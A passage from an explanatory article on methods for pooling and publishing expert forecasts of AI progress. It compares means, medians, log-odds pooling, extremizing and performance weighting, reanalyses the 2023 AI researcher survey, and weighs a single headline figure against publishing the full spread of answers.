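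The largest recent test used AI forecasters. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting questions into subquestions improved the average Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. That is a useful gain, but the subquestions also led to extra research, which could explain part of it. A reader of *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, another version of the short review, raised this objection to the whole literature, since people who have to break up a forecast usually think about it for longer. A fair test would give the same amount of time to forecasters who answer the question directly.

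The review proposes an experiment on decomposition that would take four people less than six hours each. They would make 70 forecasts between them, spending 20 minutes on each and choosing at random whether to decompose the question. A quarterly panel could run a similar test by asking a random half of its members the direct question and the other half the smaller questions that make it up, then scoring both when the question closes. Until someone has run such a test for AI, organisers who build a headline number from smaller questions should also ask about the threshold directly and publish the two results together.

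## Combining the experts' answers

The mean differs between the divided panel and the agreeing one, but the median and the geometric mean of odds don't. The table adds two more pooling rules and shows what happens if the most sceptical member of the divided panel answers 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

| Pooling rule | Agreeing panel | Divided panel | Divided panel, lowest answer 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
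| Mean | 20.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| Trimmed mean (lowest and highest answers dropped) | 20.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Median | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 19.8 | 19.8 | 13.5 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by a factor of 2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

The sceptic's forecast has fallen by less than one percentage point, from one chance in 100 to one in 10,000, but this lowers the geometric mean of odds by almost a third. Whether the pooled forecast should change that much depends on how seriously the organiser takes the sceptic's number.

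### The mean

With n experts, the formula for the mean is:

m = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Averaging the probabilities is exactly right if one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be that one. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of "Cambridge", which could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true of one city and an 80 per cent chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, its overall chance is 55 per cent. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a similar case, in which one expert gives 10 per cent, another gives 1 per cent, and the reader doesn't know which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the answer is 5.5 per cent.

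The mean also comes with a guarantee about its Brier score, the squared-error penalty. Write o for the outcome (1 for a crossing, 0 for none). Then:

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (m − o)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The last term is the panel's disagreement. The mean's penalty is therefore always lower than the average member's by exactly the disagreement, which is 0.107 on the divided panel. If AI crosses the threshold, the average member's penalty on that panel is 0.554 and the mean's is 0.448. On the agreeing panel, averaging lowers the penalty by only 0.001. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends several results about averaged forecasts from squared errors to a wide family of scores, including scores for forecasts of a quantity such as a year.

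Despite this guarantee, a single forecast can still beat the mean, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out. If AI doesn't cross the threshold, six of the ten members of the divided panel will have beaten the mean.

When a question has several possible outcomes, the mean has the further advantage that the combined probabilities still add up to 100 per cent, which medians may not. Suppose three experts forecast slow, moderate or rapid progress. The first gives these outcomes probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the second 20, 70 and 10, and the third 10, 20 and 70. The medians are 20, 20 and 10, which add up to only 50 per cent. The means are 33.3, 36.7 and 30, which add up to 100.

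The mean's main weakness is that differences between small probabilities hardly affect it. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and one puts it at 50, the mean is 5.1 per cent, and it would still be 5.0 if the nine had answered 0.001. Nearly the whole figure comes from one person, so it describes the panel's views poorly. It may still be what a government wants when deciding on precautions, because a one-in-ten chance that the alarmed expert is right is worth worrying about.

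### The median and the trimmed mean

The median's resistance to extreme answers is useful when they are careless or strategic, but it discards information when they are serious.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The organiser drops the same number of answers from each end and averages the rest. On the divided panel, dropping none gives the ordinary mean of 33 per cent, dropping one from each end gives 30, dropping two gives 26.3, dropping three gives 23.8, and dropping four leaves the two middle answers, whose average is the median of 20. Because this choice changes the headline number, the organiser should decide how many to drop before seeing the answers. On the agreeing panel, all five options give 20.

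Trimming can also remove more forecasts from one end than the other. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) tests several kinds of trimming on forecasts of large losses on the FTSE 100 share index. Some kinds can correct for forecasts that are generally too extreme or not extreme enough. The study has 90 forecasting methods and 1,800 forecast dates, which is enough data to work out how much to trim. An organiser whose panel forecasts AGI has no such record, so they would have to guess which end to trim.

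### The geometric mean of odds

This rule converts each probability to odds, averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back:

log O = average of log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

If two experts answer 10 and 1 per cent, their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, and the geometric mean of those odds is about 1 to 30, or 3.2 per cent. Adamczewski uses these numbers to show that the ordinary mean barely responds to differences between low probabilities. If the second expert answers 0.1 per cent instead of 1, the mean falls only from 5.5 to 5.05 per cent, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2 to 1.0 per cent. If the second expert has good reasons for such a low answer, the pooled figure ought to reflect them.

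A second argument for the geometric mean of odds is that, when experts agree on how much new evidence changes the odds, the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose all ten members of the divided panel agree that a new report triples the odds of AI crossing the threshold. The organiser could pool their updated answers or triple the odds of the old pooled figure. With the geometric mean of odds, both methods give 42.6 per cent. With the ordinary mean, the first gives 45.8 per cent and the second 59.7. For a panel that meets every quarter, it's convenient to have a figure that readers can update between waves in the same way the experts would.

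A weakness of the geometric mean of odds is that one person can change it a lot. If the lowest member of the agreeing panel switched from 15 to 0.01 per cent, it would drop from 19.8 to 10.5 per cent, although the other nine still answered between 16 and 25. If that person answered 0, the pooled probability would be 0, whatever the others answered. The rule is therefore best for people who take care over small probabilities, which many respondents to a large survey probably don't do.

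Moderate answers can distort an average as well as extreme ones. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* averages repeated runs of an AI forecaster. If four runs in five give about 95 per cent and the fifth fails and gives 50 per cent, the failure lowers the mean by about 9 percentage points, but lowers the forecast from averaging log odds by only about 4. The paper prefers log odds for this practical reason, but acknowledges that the mathematical guarantee about the Brier score applies to the ordinary mean.

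### Extremizing

Extremizing pushes the pooled figure away from 50 per cent by raising the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1:

extremized odds = Oᵈ

The idea is that experts who know different things should be more confident together than any of them is alone. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, one forecaster sees an image and another sees the accompanying text, and each moves from 50 per cent to 80. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had seen both should be at 94 per cent, but every rule described so far would combine the two forecasts into 80.

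With two experts, d = 2 gives exactly this result. With n experts whose evidence is independent, d should be n. If they all have the same evidence, d should be 1, which means no extremizing. For either invented panel, d = 10 would turn a forecast of about 20 per cent into one chance in 1.2 million, which nobody would believe, because ten AI experts have mostly read the same papers and used the same models. But it isn't clear whether d should be 1.1 or 3 for them.

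The experts' starting point causes a worse problem. Suppose two experts both began at 20 per cent, and each found a different reason to go up to 30. Someone who knew both reasons should be at about 42 per cent. Extremizing with d = 2 gives 16 per cent, because the formula treats 50 as the starting point, so it counts each 30 as a move down. Tammet and colleagues give a correction that divides out the common starting point, but the organiser has to know what that point was, and for a question like the chance of AGI by 2035, the experts may never have had one.

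Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. A tournament organiser can test different values of d on many closed questions, but a panel on an AI threshold might have one big question that stays open for a decade. The panel could borrow a value of d from its quarterly questions, but experts may have a different amount of independent evidence about next quarter's benchmark scores than about 2035. Without a long record of forecasts that were too cautious, it would be hard to justify a headline figure outside the range of the experts' answers, such as 5.8 per cent for the agreeing panel, whose lowest answer is 15 per cent.

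### Pooling years

When each expert supplies a whole curve, the organiser can average the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Suppose one expert's median for AGI is 2030, with a 90 per cent range from 2028 to 2032, and another's is 2060, with a range from 2058 to 2062. Averaging the years gives a median of 2045 and a range from 2043 to 2047, which is a confident forecast of a period when both experts think AGI is very unlikely to arrive. Averaging the probabilities gives a 50 per cent chance of arrival around 2030 and a 50 per cent chance around 2060, which keeps the disagreement in the forecast.

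Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, shows that this happens generally. When the organiser averages values at fixed probabilities, the width of the combined range doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. He checked the method on 49 expert panels, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit, using questions with known answers. The averaged ranges failed a standard statistical test of accuracy in 28 of the 49 studies. When he averaged the experts' probabilities instead, the results failed in only two.

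Using medians largely avoids the choice between combining probabilities and combining years. With an odd number of experts, the median probability for 2040 is at least 50 per cent if and only if the median year for a 50 per cent chance is 2040 or earlier, because both mean that a majority of experts give at least 50 per cent by 2040. The same holds for any other year and probability, so the two methods produce the same curve. With an even number of experts, the median is usually taken as the midpoint of the two middle answers, which can make the curves differ slightly.

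### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, for example, collected thousands of answers. Half of the respondents gave years and half gave probabilities, so the survey team had to fit a full curve to each person's answers before combining the curves. It used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can pass through any two of the three points a respondent gave, but usually not all three.

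The team chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. Adamczewski objects that this treats a five-point error at 99 per cent the same as one at 50 per cent, although the error at 99 per cent changes the odds far more. For one respondent who gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent, which multiplied the odds by 777. Adamczewski judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15 per cent of the data. He replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points. He developed these himself and their details are proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others could check the results.

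The change hardly affected the combined forecast. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones mattered so little. An organiser should still use curves that match people's answers, particularly if anyone will look at individual forecasts, but the choice of pooling rule deserves more attention.

He couldn't use most of the rules for combining the answers. The mean was useless because a few respondents gave enormous numbers of years. For an even chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

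The geometric mean of odds failed because, for almost any year, many respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 100 per cent, and many people had typed those numbers themselves. A single 0 or 100 forces the pooled probability to that value, and if both are present the result is undefined. Computers make this worse because they can store a probability of a billionth of a billionth but round one minus that number to exactly 1. Very confident optimists would therefore count as certain when equally confident sceptics didn't.

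Adamczewski tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones, which statisticians call winsorizing. An organiser might treat everything below 1 per cent as 1 and everything above 99 as 99. On the divided panel with the sceptic at 0.01 per cent, this would raise the geometric mean of odds from 13.5 per cent back to 19.8. With limits of 10 and 90 per cent, it would be 31.3, close to the ordinary mean.

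He found roughly the same match in the survey, where the mean of probabilities behaved like a geometric mean of odds with forecasts below 10 per cent raised to 10 and those above 90 per cent lowered to 90. He considers those limits extreme, since the survey had asked people for the years at which they reached 10 and 90 per cent. He rejected winsorizing for a headline figure because the limits affect the result so much and he saw no objective way to set them.

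That left the mean and the median of the probabilities. For all six milestones he plotted, including those for surgeons, truck drivers and AI researchers, the median curve started below the mean and later overtook it. The median therefore gives a later date for a 20 per cent chance and an earlier one for 80 per cent, so using it makes the combined forecast look more certain.

The answers about automating every occupation show why. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities, and a minority with high ones pulled up the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two humps, one near 0 and the other near 100 per cent. For 2500, most respondents were almost certain, but a minority of sceptics pulled down the mean. The answers about tasks followed a milder version of this pattern, without two clear humps.

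When the answers form two humps, the median can be even less stable than on the divided panel. If 51 experts say 2 per cent and 49 say 98, the median is 2 and the mean is 49. If two of the sceptics change sides, the median jumps to 98 and the mean rises only to 51. A median curve can therefore climb steeply over a few decades because high answers have become the majority, even if hardly any expert expects the chance to rise that fast.

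The table compares the dates from the original method with those from Adamczewski's. Researchers gave these forecasts in 2023, and the dates are now of historical interest only.

| Question and pooling rule | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

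The survey team published 2116 as the date for an even chance on occupations, slightly later than the date in Adamczewski's comparison. His own row makes two changes at once, merging the questions about tasks and occupations and switching from the mean to the median. More people had answered about tasks, so he resampled the answers about occupations to give the two questions equal weight. Merging the questions could account for most of the move from 2047 to 2073.

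The two mean curves reach 80 per cent in 2110 and 2843, so their average would have to reach it between those dates. The combined median reaches it in 2103, so merging the questions can't fully explain the earlier date. Since the new curves made little difference, taking the median instead of the mean must have brought the date forward.

Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same answer whether it is applied to years or to probabilities, and he rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low". That rating seems fair, because the median limits the influence of people who enter 0 without thinking but also makes a deeply split profession look more certain than it is.

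### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser writes about ten questions from the panel's own field, whose answers the organiser knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix on the method, describes the version in which experts give three values for each quantity. They should think the truth has a 5 per cent chance of being below the first value, 50 per cent for the second and 95 per cent for the third.

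These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert would find 5 per cent of the true answers in the lowest interval, 45 per cent in each of the middle two, and 5 per cent in the highest. Write qⱼ for these expected shares, sⱼ for the shares the expert actually got, and N for the number of questions. The organiser calculates:

r = 2N × Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / qⱼ)

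If the shares match perfectly, r is 0. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, get an r at least as large as the one observed. The organiser looks up this probability in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are, compared with a flat distribution over the full range of the panel's answers. Doubling the score roughly corresponds to halving the distance between the 5 and 95 per cent values. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The pooled forecast is the weighted mean of the experts' probabilities.

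Here are two invented experts who have answered ten test questions.

| | True answers in each interval, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with sensible ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Expert with narrow ranges | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.003 |

The second expert's ranges are much narrower, but they missed six of the ten answers, so the first expert gets more than 99 per cent of the weight. Cooke designed the model so that calibration would dominate, because he didn't want experts to make up for inaccuracy with confidence.

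He also has a reason not to add up scores for individual questions, the way panels do with the Brier score. Suppose an expert gives heads a 50 per cent chance on each of 100 coin tosses. The total penalty is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would show that the expert was badly wrong about the coin. The calibration score is calculated from all the answers together, so it can detect this error.

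### Do performance weights work?

*Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) compares performance weights with equal weights in 58 studies. Performance weights had the higher combined score for calibration and information in 53 of them. But the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to grade the results, which gives performance weights an unfair advantage.

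A fairer test sets the weights on some of the questions and grades the forecasts on the rest. Performance weights did better here too, and the odds of such a margin arising by chance were less than one in five million, though that doesn't show the margin is large. With so few questions, the results can depend on how the researchers split them, and the test can't include the step that chooses the best cut-off.

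Cooke and colleagues therefore tried shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, to see how much the experts' scores would vary if no expert were really better than another. The real scores usually varied more than the shuffled ones. But if they had concluded in every study that some experts were better, they would have expected to be wrong in a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

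Hanea and Nane (2021) defend the model in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, but acknowledge that part of the field still rejects it. They write that equal weights often do about as well for central estimates, and that performance weights are better for describing uncertainty. The results from the 49 panels in Cooke's study of averaged ranges fit this. The statistical test rejected equally weighted forecasts in two panels and performance-weighted ones in three, so both were usually acceptable. But the performance-weighted forecasts had about twice the average information score (1.01 against 0.49), which means their ranges were considerably narrower.

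Ten questions are also too few to make fine distinctions between experts. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical ranges, but one of them also gives four medians that are exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 for calibration and the other scores 0.83, because of how the model counts answers that equal the median. Hanea and Nane conclude that such differences shouldn't be taken seriously, yet the model multiplies each expert's weight by the score. If the two had similar information scores, the expert with four perfect medians would get about half as much weight as the other.

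The most serious gap in the evidence is that researchers seldom learn the answers to the questions a panel was set up to forecast. They have to validate the model on more test questions instead, which mostly shows that people who do well on some test questions do well on others.

The choice of weights can also change the result greatly. According to Cooke, the cut-off that gives the best combined score usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. On the divided panel, the headline figure would be about 2.5 per cent if only the experts at 2 and 3 per cent kept any weight, and about 85 per cent if only those at 80 and 90 per cent did.

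### Test questions for AI

Hanea and Nane rank test questions by their closeness to the panel's subject and by whether the answer exists yet. The table applies their ranking to AI, with invented examples.

| | Nobody knows the answer yet | The answer exists, but the experts don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Highest FrontierMath score at the end of next quarter (most desirable) | Results of a completed but unpublished capability test (reasonable) |
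| Neighbouring subject | Capacity of the largest AI data centre in a year's time (reasonable) | Last year's sales of a particular chip, before publication (last resort) |

LEAP, a quarterly panel, is already collecting some of these. Its fourth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, included questions on technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the construction of very large data centres.

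The test questions should have the same format as the main one, because skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. Questions about quantities are a reasonable test for experts who will forecast a year. If the main question is whether a threshold will be reached, the organiser would need many more test questions, because it takes dozens of forecasts at 20 per cent to see whether about a fifth of the events occur. Even for quantities, Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 questions where time allows, rather than the traditional eight to ten.

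Calibration is also harder to score in AI because one strong new model can raise the scores on many benchmarks in the same month. The calibration score treats the questions as independent, so an expert who failed to foresee that model could be penalised for ten separate mistakes, and another could get all ten questions right through one lucky guess. The organiser can reduce this problem by spreading the questions over several years and mixing benchmark scores with prices, revenue, chip supply and the use of AI at work.

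The organiser should keep equal weights for the headline forecast, and publish the performance-weighted figure as an experiment, until there is evidence that people who forecast next quarter's benchmarks well are also better at forecasting AGI.

### Choosing a rule and naming it

The mean is best when the figure will go into a calculation of expected losses, or when the organiser thinks one of several incompatible views is right but can't tell which. It is also the simplest option for probabilities that must add up to 100 per cent. The median suits a large open survey, where some people will answer carelessly. A trimmed mean is a reasonable alternative if the organiser wants the outer answers to have some influence.

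The geometric mean of odds suits a small group of practised forecasters whose small probabilities reflect what they believe. The organiser should set lower and upper limits on the probabilities in advance, so that a single answer of 0 can't make the combined forecast 0. Extremizing and performance weights both need a record of forecasts on resolved questions similar to the main one, which few AI panels have.

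A record can also help an organiser choose between the simpler rules, but only with a suitable score. Tammet and colleagues prove that when two forecasts are combined, the mean, the geometric mean of odds and the product of the odds always fall on the same side of 50 per cent. Counting how often each rule was on the right side would therefore show no difference between them, but the Brier score would.

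Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, is a good example of how to label combined forecasts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) explains that it uses medians for single events and means for sets of outcomes, so that each set adds up to 100 per cent. The group also publishes a separate, adjusted version of the experts' forecasts, so readers can see both the original answers and the organisers' changes. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) explains that the adjustment accounts for the experts' record of excess pessimism.

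A panel on AI progress can do the same in one line. If the organiser pools the answers at all, the divided panel's result could read "20 per cent (median of ten experts; mean 33 per cent)", and the agreeing panel's could read "20 per cent (median of ten experts; mean 20 per cent)".

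## Publishing one figure or publishing the disagreement

Attentive readers can tell from a label such as "20 per cent (median of ten experts; mean 33 per cent)" that the answers were lopsided. They can't tell that nobody on the divided panel answered between 10 and 30 per cent, or that four of the ten think the event is at least as likely as not. The organiser could instead publish all ten answers and let readers interpret them. Risk analysts were arguing about whether to publish one figure or the full set of answers long before anyone polled experts on AI.

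### The case for one figure

Pooling usually improves accuracy. The squared error of the mean forecast is never larger than the members' average squared error. Over many questions, the mean also tends to be more accurate than most members, because the people who beat it on one question seldom beat it on the next. Suppose one expert gives two events probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, another gives them 10 and 90, and both events happen. A different expert beats the mean of 50 per cent on each question, but over the two questions each expert has an average squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the mean.

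Clemen and Winkler (1999), in a paper on combining experts' probabilities in risk analysis, wrote that the reason for using several experts is to get as much information as possible. An organiser who collects their forecasts without combining them leaves the hardest step to readers, most of whom know less about the subject.

This argument is weaker for a panel with one big question, where several members' forecasts will be more accurate than the mean whatever happens. But a government that acts on hundreds of forecasts can still expect to benefit from pooling overall.

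Anyone who has to act also needs a single probability, or has to behave as if they had one. A minister has to decide whether to fund a retraining programme even when only some of the experts think it will probably be needed. If the organiser doesn't combine the answers, the minister will do it informally, perhaps by following the most famous expert or the one they spoke to most recently. An organiser who fixes a rule in advance at least treats every answer the same way.

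A range also lets readers pick the end they like. Given "3 to 60 per cent", a campaigner can quote only the 60 and a company opposed to regulation only the 3. Adamczewski made a similar complaint about the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which gave equal prominence to two forecasts, one for when every task could be automated and one for every occupation. He found evidence that the date for tasks, which was decades earlier, had been reported far more widely, and he argued that the lack of a single headline result had left room for selective interpretation.

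Publishing a single figure shifts some of that selection to the organiser, although fixing the pooling rule in advance limits how much the organiser can select. Readers can still pick the panel they prefer, and the organiser can give the range in the same sentence as the headline figure.

The last argument for publishing one figure is that readers need a single line to follow over time. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) charts the outlook for American output and shows only the median from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey. The chart also includes the official figures, the mean of a newspaper's survey and two other forecasts, so a band around each would have made it hard to read. Forecasts from a quarterly AI panel will appear on similar charts.

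But the average can stay the same while individual forecasts change. The European Central Bank (ECB) also surveys forecasters every quarter, and in July the ECB (2026) reported that their average forecast for inflation in 2026 was unchanged at 2.7 per cent. Some forecasters had lowered their figures because energy prices fell after fighting in the Middle East eased. Others had raised theirs because the conflict had lasted longer than they expected. A reader who saw only the average would have missed these changes.

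### The case against combining

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has questioned experts about subjects from climate change to the cost of small nuclear reactors. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a 2014 set of slides, he advises that organisers should generally display the range of answers rather than combine them. He argues that if experts have very different models of the science, the combined forecast may not represent anybody's judgement.

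The divided panel could easily be a case of this. Perhaps the five lowest experts think current methods will stall before AI can do whole jobs, and most of the others think AI is about to speed up its own development. A figure of 20 per cent fits neither view, like a forecast of moderate rain made because one forecaster expects a storm and another expects sunshine.

Morgan is firmest about forecasts that will go into a non-linear model, in which doubling an input doesn't necessarily double the output. Suppose one expert thinks some measure of AI capability doubles every 4 months and another thinks it doubles every 12. Over two years they expect 64-fold and fourfold growth, which averages 34-fold. Averaging the doubling times first gives 8 months, which implies only eightfold growth. Averaging the experts' full probability distributions avoids this problem when the model has one input. With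 several inputs, pooling each one separately discards the information about which answers came from the same expert.

David Keith, who had surveyed climate scientists with Morgan, objected in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) that pooling treats the share of experts who hold a view as if it were the probability that the view is right. If the organiser of the divided panel invites three more people who share one sceptic's model and also answer 2 per cent, the median falls from 20 to 5 per cent and the mean from 33 to 26, even though nobody has produced any new evidence.

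This matters more if the organiser follows Morgan's advice to include all the major perspectives in a field rather than a representative sample of experts. A perspective with two supporters in the whole profession might then get one seat, the same as a perspective with two thousand. An average of the panel's answers would measure neither the profession's opinion nor the strength of the evidence. Publishing every answer doesn't fully solve this, because readers will still judge support for a view by counting dots on the chart, but it at least lets them see which experts gave similar reasons.

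Roger Cooke has a good reply to the complaint that a pooled forecast may be a number no expert believes. Cooke (2007) expects experts to disagree when the science is uncertain, and thinks the scientific method eventually brings them to agree. A panel can't speed that up, but the people who need a decision can agree on transparent rules for turning the answers into a forecast, and accept the result before they know what it will be. Their consensus is about the procedure, so the forecast doesn't have to match any expert's view.

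That works well for a dam or a volcano, where the parties have to decide something together and the organiser can test the experts on similar questions. A published AI forecast has thousands of readers who never agreed to any rules. Some will reject the median and others the panel, and they can't redo the calculation without the experts' individual answers. Morgan doesn't rule out combining altogether. His paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), discusses when it makes sense and when it doesn't.

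A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, shows how much information an average can leave out. Between April and June 2026, CFR asked foreign policy experts what AI would look like in 2035 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports the results of two questions that respondents answered on a slider from 0 to 100.

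Most answers on whether countries would have coherent rules for AI clustered at the low end of the scale, with a mean of 32 and a median of 29. Either number summarises the group fairly, though both are positions on a scale rather than probabilities. The other question was whether only two or three actors would be able to build the most advanced AI, or dozens would. Forty-six per cent expected concentration and 54 per cent expected the ability to spread. Because the two groups were so close in size, an average would probably have landed near the middle, but only 10 per cent put the slider between 40 and 60.

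The Council on Foreign Relations reported the split instead of an average of 50. Its summary suggested that the two groups held incompatible views of how AI develops. One expected better models to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford, and the other expected new methods to make models smaller and cheaper. A government could plan for either outcome, or look for signs of which was happening, but it could do little with the average.

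One figure can also look more exact than the knowledge behind it. Morgan's slides include a chart of published estimates of the speed of light, including values that a group of physicists recommended after considering possible errors. For more than two decades, the margins of error on the recommended values didn't include the best modern measurement, even though physicists had instruments and could repeat their measurements.

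Forecasts of AI catastrophe have much less evidence behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) opens by acknowledging that such forecasts vary wildly. Two sentences later, it states that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. Most readers will remember the 0.3 per cent figure. Publishing a range does not solve this on its own, because the endpoints of "3 to 60 per cent" also look exact and depend on a few people.

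### A decision with a 25 per cent threshold

A city council can spend £1 million on preparing for AI to cross the threshold. If AI does cross it by the deadline, the preparation will save £4 million. If it doesn't, the money is wasted. With a probability p, the expected gain in millions of pounds is:

expected gain = 4p − 1

The gain is positive when p is above 25 per cent. The two panels give the council the following advice.

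| | Divided panel | Agreeing panel |
|---|---|---|
| Using the mean | Prepare (33.1 per cent) | Don't prepare (20 per cent) |
| Using the median | Don't prepare (20 per cent) | Don't prepare (20 per cent) |
| Experts above 25 per cent | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The council's decision is easy with the agreeing panel, because even the highest answer, 25 per cent, only reaches the break-even point. The council needn't choose between experts or pooling rules. With the divided panel, the decision depends on which experts the council believes, and an organiser who published only the median would be making that judgement for the council without telling it.

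If the council thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the mean and prepare, for an expected gain of £324,000. It might first pay for research into which expert's model is correct. If the research supported the expert who gave 90 per cent, the council would prepare and expect to gain £2.6 million, but if it supported the one who gave 1 per cent, the council would not spend money on preparing. Averaged over all ten experts, the expected gain after such research is £740,000, so the research is worth up to £416,000.

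For the agreeing panel, the same research is worth nothing. Whichever expert turned out to be right, the council still wouldn't prepare.

Both councils would gain from better evidence about AI, but only the one with the divided panel would gain from finding out why its experts disagree. Knowing for certain whether AI will cross the threshold would be worth £600,000 to the council whose panel agrees and £669,000 to the other. These are upper limits, because no real study would settle either question completely. Still, they show why Morgan warns against treating a panel as a cheap substitute for research. Publishing "20 per cent" can make a question look settled when the experts' answers are a good reason to study it further.

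Another council with a cheaper remedy for the same danger might prepare if the chance exceeds 10 per cent. All ten members of the agreeing panel would tell it to prepare, but only five members of the divided panel would. So agreement doesn't always favour doing nothing. An organiser can't know every reader's threshold, but can publish how many experts put the chance above 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75 per cent. For the divided panel, those counts are 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2.

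### What readers can recover from each format

Organisers of AI forecasts have tried most of the possible compromises between one number and a full list.

| Format | Example | What readers can work out | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median with interquartile range | LEAP | Where the middle half of the answers lies | The mean, and whether there are two camps |
| Pooled curve with a band | Adamczewski | The median and the middle half for any year | Any one expert's curve |
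| Every answer plotted without names | CFR | The mean, the median and any camps | Who gave which answer |
| Forecasts under each person's name | AI Futures Project | Each person's view, reasons and revisions | What people outside the group think |
| Median and spread, no individual scores | Frontier Watch | Roughly how far the scores differ | Whether there are two camps |

A median with an interquartile range takes little space and distinguishes the divided panel from the agreeing one, but it can't show the gap in the divided panel's answers. A third panel with answers of 1, 2, 3, 10, 18, 22, 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent would have the same median and interquartile range, although two of its members gave answers close to 20 per cent.

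The summary would also not be enough for the council with the 25 per cent threshold. With ten experts, a median of 20 and a range of 3 to 60, the mean could be anywhere from 24.6 to 38.9 per cent, and three, four or five experts could be above 25. Adding one line with the mean and the counts would fix both problems.

LEAP's readers also need to remember that the range around its AGI date shows a typical expert's uncertainty, not the disagreement between experts.

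Adamczewski's chart of the 2023 survey shows a median curve with a shaded band for the middle half of researchers' probabilities. The version published with the original analysis showed a random selection of individual curves instead. He rates his confidence that showing the range is an improvement as "very high", but he has doubts about the median. The edges of the band don't follow particular people, though, so somebody near the bottom in 2048 might be near the middle by 2103.

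He also suggests wording for people who have no room for a chart. The full version gives the median probabilities, 20 per cent by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103, and then the range of the middle half of answers for each year. For 2103, that range was 25 to 100 per cent. The wording is a useful model because it separates the uncertainty in the median curve from the disagreement among researchers. He acknowledges that it simplifies by describing what "the median expert thinks" about years that nobody was directly asked about.

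His shorter versions are less successful. One keeps only the two probabilities, and the shortest says that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That is better than a single year, as he argues, but it doesn't show how the experts disagreed, and many readers will assume that the two dates are the experts' earliest and latest guesses. If there is room for only one sentence, it would be better to give the range of the middle half of the answers for 2048, from 1 to 60 per cent.

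Plotting every answer lets readers make their own calculations. The questionnaire for CFR's survey *AI and the Next Global Order* told respondents that their estimates might appear as anonymous points in an interactive chart. If each point combines one person's answers to both questions, readers can also see whether people who expect a few actors to dominate AI also expect weak rules, which separate averages couldn't show. Asking permission on the form was sensible because going back to hundreds of people later would be awkward.

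The AI Futures Project goes furthest, by publishing forecasts under the forecasters' names. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Eli Lifland's median for the Automated Coder had moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo's had moved by a similar amount, to mid 2028, so the two were still about two years apart. A combined median would have shown the move but not the remaining gap.

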